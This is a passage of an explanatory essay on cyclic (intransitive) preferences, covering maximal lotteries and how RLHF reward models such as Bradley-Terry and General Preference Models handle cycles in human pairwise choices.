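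A large cyclic component can come from noise rather than cyclic preferences, especially when there are many options. Three options have three margins, which can vary in three independent ways. A scale can account for two of these, leaving one for the cyclic component. Ten options have 45 margins, and a scale can account for only nine of the 45 ways they can vary, leaving 36. If the margins were random noise of equal size, the cyclic component would average a third of the total with three options and 80 per cent with ten.

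The margins also have to measure strength. Suppose an observer records every preference as 1, however strong it is. Someone who ranks Billy above Joey and Joey above Micky then has margins of 1, 1 and −1 round the cycle. These add up to 1, so a ninth of the total seems to be cyclic, though her ranking is consistent. Zwicker uses this to explain Condorcet's paradox. When the three girls vote, their scales cancel because each boy comes first once, second once and last once, but their small cyclic components all point the same way and add up.

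With more than three options, the cyclic component is still unique, but there may be several ways to break it down into three-option cycles. Singh and Davidov note that a cycle among options 2, 3 and 4 is equivalent to a particular combination of three cycles that all involve option 1. They look for the explanation that uses the fewest cycles, which is a reasonable preference for simplicity, but they acknowledge that data generally cannot confirm the assumption behind it.

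### Choosing when every option loses

For each of the three options, the person with margins of 3, 2 and 1 prefers one of the other two. If she has to choose, she could pick a, which is highest on the closest scale, but she would have to ignore her preference for c over a. If the three margins were equal, all three options would tie on the scale, so it would not help her choose.

Another approach is to narrow the choice to the top cycle, the smallest group of options in which every member beats every option outside the group. In the example with eight outcomes, it consists of A, B and C. If one option beats all the others, the top cycle contains only that option. For a girl who cycles among Billy, Joey and Micky but prefers each of them to a fourth boy, the top cycle supports the modest advice to avoid the fourth.

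But the group can be too large. In the earlier example of the boys scored from 1 to 3 for kindness, looks and humour, suppose the girl also knows Danny, who scores half a point less than Billy on every quality.

| | Kindness | Looks | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billy | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Danny | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Joey | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Micky | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If she counts wins, Danny beats Joey on kindness and looks, Joey beats Micky, Micky beats Billy, and Billy beats Danny. All four boys are now in the top cycle, although she has no reason to choose Danny when Billy is available.

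The mathematician Peter Fishburn developed a more selective answer, the maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras had introduced in 1965. The person chooses at random, with probabilities such that she prefers no other lottery to the one she uses. For the margins of 3, 2 and 1, she should choose a with probability 1/3, b with probability 1/6 and c with probability 1/2. Her average margins in favour of this lottery are then:

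- against a: (1/6)(−3) + (1/2)(1) = 0
- against b: (1/3)(3) + (1/2)(−2) = 0
- against c: (1/3)(−1) + (1/6)(2) = 0

Any other lottery is a mixture of a, b and c, so the margin against it is zero too.

With three options in a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Option c therefore gets the highest probability, even though it ties with b for lowest on the closest scale. Only b beats c, and b loses heavily to a.

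For the four boys, the maximal lottery gives a probability of one third to each of Billy, Joey and Micky, and zero to Danny. If one option beats all the others, it gets the whole probability. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a maximal lottery always exists for a finite set of options because it is the best strategy in a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved that such a strategy always exists in these games.

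The calculation relies on a linearity assumption. If lottery $p$ gives option $x$ with probability $p_x$, and lottery $q$ gives option $y$ with probability $q_y$, then the strength of preference for $p$ over $q$ is

$$V(p,q) = \sum_{x,y} p_x\, q_y\, v(x,y).$$

In other words, she values a chance of an option in proportion to its probability, and compares the two lotteries as if she drew from each separately. This is a strong assumption, though less demanding than expected utility theory because $v$ can contain cycles.

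A best mixture exists whenever preferences are continuous and convex, even if they are not fully linear. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) credits Hugo Sonnenschein with proving this in 1971. Convexity means roughly that if she prefers both x and y to z, she also prefers any mixture of x and y to z.

But people may not want to randomise, in which case their preferences are not convex. A tenant may prefer either of two flats to a third, yet prefer the third to drawing lots between the first two. She may think an important decision should be made for a reason, and that the result of a draw is not a reason to live in one flat rather than the other.

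After the draw, she also still prefers another option to the one she holds. If she gets a, for example, she would rather have c. Brandl and Brandt argue that a money pump cannot tempt someone who can choose any mixture, because she will pick her favourite and never want to exchange it. That is true until the draw takes place, but Gustafsson's trader, who waits for the result before making an offer, could still exploit her unless she can commit herself to the outcome.

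A mixture is more attractive when it can divide something other than probability, such as money. Brandl and Brandt give the example of 100 delegates dividing a national budget. A majority prefers proposal A to B by 40 votes, B to C by 10, and C to A by 10. The maximal lottery gives A and B a probability of 1/6 each and C a probability of 2/3. Instead of drawing lots, the delegates can combine the proposals in these proportions, which puts 25 per cent of the money into education and 30 per cent into health. However, the linearity assumption then rules out diminishing returns and projects that work only if another department also gets enough money.

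People can divide their time in the same way. Foster's bohemian could spend some years in security and some in adventure. But each switch between them has drawbacks, and the order of the years may matter to him, while a maximal lottery specifies only the proportions.

### What an AI would infer from cyclic choices

Foster asked what would happen if an AI tried to maximise human utility but could infer it only from people's behaviour. Developers now do something similar with language models, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that gives each response a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score higher.

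The reward model usually assumes that people choose as Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described in 1952:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}.$$

Here $r(x)$ is the reward for response $x$. The probability of choosing one response over another is 50 per cent when their rewards are equal and rises to 95 per cent when its reward is 3 points higher. The logarithm of the odds of choosing $x$ over $y$ is $r(x) - r(y)$, so these logarithms must add up to zero round any cycle. The model therefore imposes a scale before it is fitted to any choices, and can treat cyclic choices only as noise.

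Suppose the margins of 3, 2 and 1 are log odds. The person then chooses a over b 95 per cent of the time, b over c 88 per cent, and c over a 73 per cent. If the AI sees each pair equally often and has unlimited data, the best-fitting reward for a is about 0.4 higher than for b, and the reward for b is about 0.1 higher than for c.

| Choice | Actual frequency | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
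| a over b | 95% | 60% |
| b over c | 88% | 53% |
| c over a | 73% | 38% |

The AI would wrongly conclude that she prefers a to c and that she is nearly indifferent among all three, even though her preferences are clear.

Training the language model can then magnify the mistake. In the standard method, the probability of each response after training is proportional to its original probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the training favours high rewards. If a, b and c are equally likely at first and $\beta$ is 10, the trained model will give response a more than 97 per cent of the time, even though the person receiving it would usually choose c over a.

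Foster was right that the AI might look for something that does not exist, but it would find a utility function whether or not the person had one. The function it found would depend partly on the questions it asked. Suppose it asked only about a against b and b against c. A scale that puts a 5 points above c fits those answers perfectly, and predicts that she will choose a over c 99 per cent of the time. The error would not show up in the data until somebody asked her to choose between a and c.

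Halpern and colleagues explain that if there are enough comparisons and the reward model can give each response any number, the method ranks responses by how often they win against a random alternative. This is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the eighteenth century. In the example, a wins 61 per cent of its comparisons, b 46 per cent and c 43 per cent.

Such a ranking depends on which alternatives are in the data. Halpern and colleagues are particularly concerned about near-duplicates, because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose the data contain two copies of c, between which the person is indifferent. Option b usually beats both copies, so it now wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. Option a wins only 50 per cent, so b replaces it as the favourite. If her choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, the extra copy would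 not change the order. Adding the copy also leaves a maximal lottery unchanged, except that the two copies share c's probability.

Developers often simplify the data further by recording only the majority's choice in each pair. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then ranks responses by the number of pairs they win. Here a, b and c win one each, so they tie, and the AI learns no preference among them.

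### One person's cycle or a crowd's

No replacement for the Bradley-Terry formula lets a reward model avoid the problem. Suppose that, in every pair of responses, the one people choose more than half the time must have the higher reward. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such a reward exists if and only if the pairwise preferences are transitive. This is the earlier result about utility functions, applied to majority choices.

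Its example of a cycle is Condorcet's paradox, and much of this research also concerns disagreement between people. If each person compares only one pair, an AI that learns from the pooled answers cannot tell whether any individual has cyclic preferences or the cycle only appears when different people's answers are combined, even with a million answers.

Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population indifferent between two responses from one evenly split between strong, opposite preferences. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how common each type of person is. They also mention response times as evidence of preference strength, which is how Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used them.

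### Learning the pairs directly

Benavoli and Azzimonti describe how an AI can learn a function that takes two options and predicts which one a person will choose, rather than giving each option its own number. This function can reproduce a cycle because its predictions do not have to fit a scale, but it needs a lot of data. An AI that uses a utility function and has seen a person choose a over b and b over c can predict that they will choose a over c. With an unrestricted pairwise function, it has to learn from examples that people's choices are usually transitive.

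Recent methods restrict the function without ruling out cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced the General Preference Model, which represents each response by a list of numbers instead of a single number. In the simplest version, the list has two numbers, and each response is an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a circle. The margin for x over y is the sine of the angle from x anticlockwise to y. If three arrows are a third of a turn apart, each beats the next one anticlockwise by about 0.87, which makes a cycle.

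The researchers tested the model on four datasets built around cycles, such as one among honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. It predicted every choice correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50 and 63 per cent. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so no model of that kind could have scored much above 67 per cent. The test therefore confirms that the new model can learn cycles, but it does not show that people's ordinary judgements of responses contain many.

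*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this approach has the same mathematical form as Fishburn's theory of preferences among lotteries. In both, the strength of preference changes sign when the options swap places, and is linear in each option.

The circle cannot represent a fourth response that is better than all three in a cycle. Its arrow would have to be less than half a turn clockwise from each of the others, but three arrows that form a cycle are spread round the whole circle, so no position works. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer lists of numbers solve this problem for some cycles, but that for any fixed length there is a cycle for which no list can represent a response better than all its members.

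They therefore add an ordinary reward back in:

$$s(x,y) = \big[r(x) - r(y)\big] + \text{cyclic component}.$$

This is the same split into a scale and a cycle, but the AI learns both parts from people's choices. A response with a high enough reward can beat every response in a cycle, however complicated the cycle.

One artificial dataset contained three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. The models' accuracy on it first rose from 50 to about 75 per cent as they learned which response was best, then towards 100 per cent as they learned the cycle. Huang and colleagues' model completed the first stage sooner than the General Preference Model and ended up more accurate.

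The improvement was much smaller on RewardBench 2, a standard test in which a reward model picks the best of four responses. With a 2-billion-parameter language model, Huang and colleagues' method scored 57.6 per cent, compared with 56.4 for the better General Preference Model and 55.9 for Bradley-Terry. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 71.0, and the other two both scored 70.1. These gains are weak evidence that people's preferences are cyclic, because picking the best of four responses does not require cyclic preferences, and a more flexible model can do better for other reasons.

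We also can't use the trained model to measure how cyclic the preferences were. The two parts separate cleanly only if the arrows average to zero, and Huang and colleagues found that theirs did not. They suggest that the "cyclic" part may include some of the scale.

### From predicting choices to making them

An AI that can predict every choice in a cycle still has to decide what to do. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model so that its responses do as well as possible against those of any rival model. Halpern and colleagues show that, for a single question with a fixed list of possible responses, this leads to the maximal lottery. In practice, developers approximate this lottery by training the model against versions of itself, with a penalty that keeps it close to the starting model.

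The choice of method matters even without a cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulated a population in which 40% of people rank R first, G second and B last, and 60% rank B first, R second and G last. Standard training gave nearly all the probability to R, and a method based on maximal lotteries gave nearly all of it to B. Either result is defensible, since R is a compromise that everyone ranks first or second and B is the majority's favourite.

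Halpern and colleagues also report a guarantee for maximal lotteries. If an AI has only anonymous pairwise comparisons and is meant to give people a high average utility, the maximal lottery does about as well in the worst case as any method could. The proof assumes that each person has a utility function and chooses with Bradley-Terry noise. The guarantee is therefore a reason to use maximal lotteries when people disagree, but not when a single person's own preferences form a cycle.

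Randomising is less strange for a language model than for a tenant, because language models usually already generate words partly at random. If thousands of people ask the same question, a mixture of responses may represent their disagreement better than any single response. But someone who asks only once gets one response, and may prefer another.

A different proposal is that the AI should treat a cycle as a sign that it does not know what is better. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have utility functions in the strict sense. He was thinking of moral principles that each seem right but together rank possible populations in a cycle. He argues that learning values from human supervisors would not solve the problem, because the supervisors' choices between two options would reflect the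 same conflict.

He suggests that the AI should leave some comparisons open, and proves that it must leave at least two open in any such cycle. Suppose an AI learns that a girl prefers Billy to Joey, Joey to Micky and Micky to Billy, and leaves only the last comparison open. The first two preferences still imply that Billy is better than Micky, so that comparison is not really open. If the AI also leaves open whether she prefers Joey to Micky, her remaining preference for Billy over Joey doesn't settle either comparison.

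Eckersley lists several things an AI could do when it faces an open comparison:

- do nothing
- ask a person
- choose at random
- search for an option that is clearly better
- treat the options as equally good
- do research that might settle the question

He admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing, for example, can be the worst choice in an emergency.

His proposal is wrong as a description of the girl, because she has a definite preference in every pair. It is better as a rule for acting on her behalf. The AI can't tell from her answers which boy to favour, and any choice it made for her would go against a preference she has expressed. If there is time, asking her is the best of Eckersley's options. Like Tversky's students, she may not have noticed her cycle, so the AI could show her the three choices and ask how much kindness would make up for a lack of humour. If she can answer,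 she may settle on a ranking of her own. If she can't, it is at least clear that the AI should not choose among the three for her.
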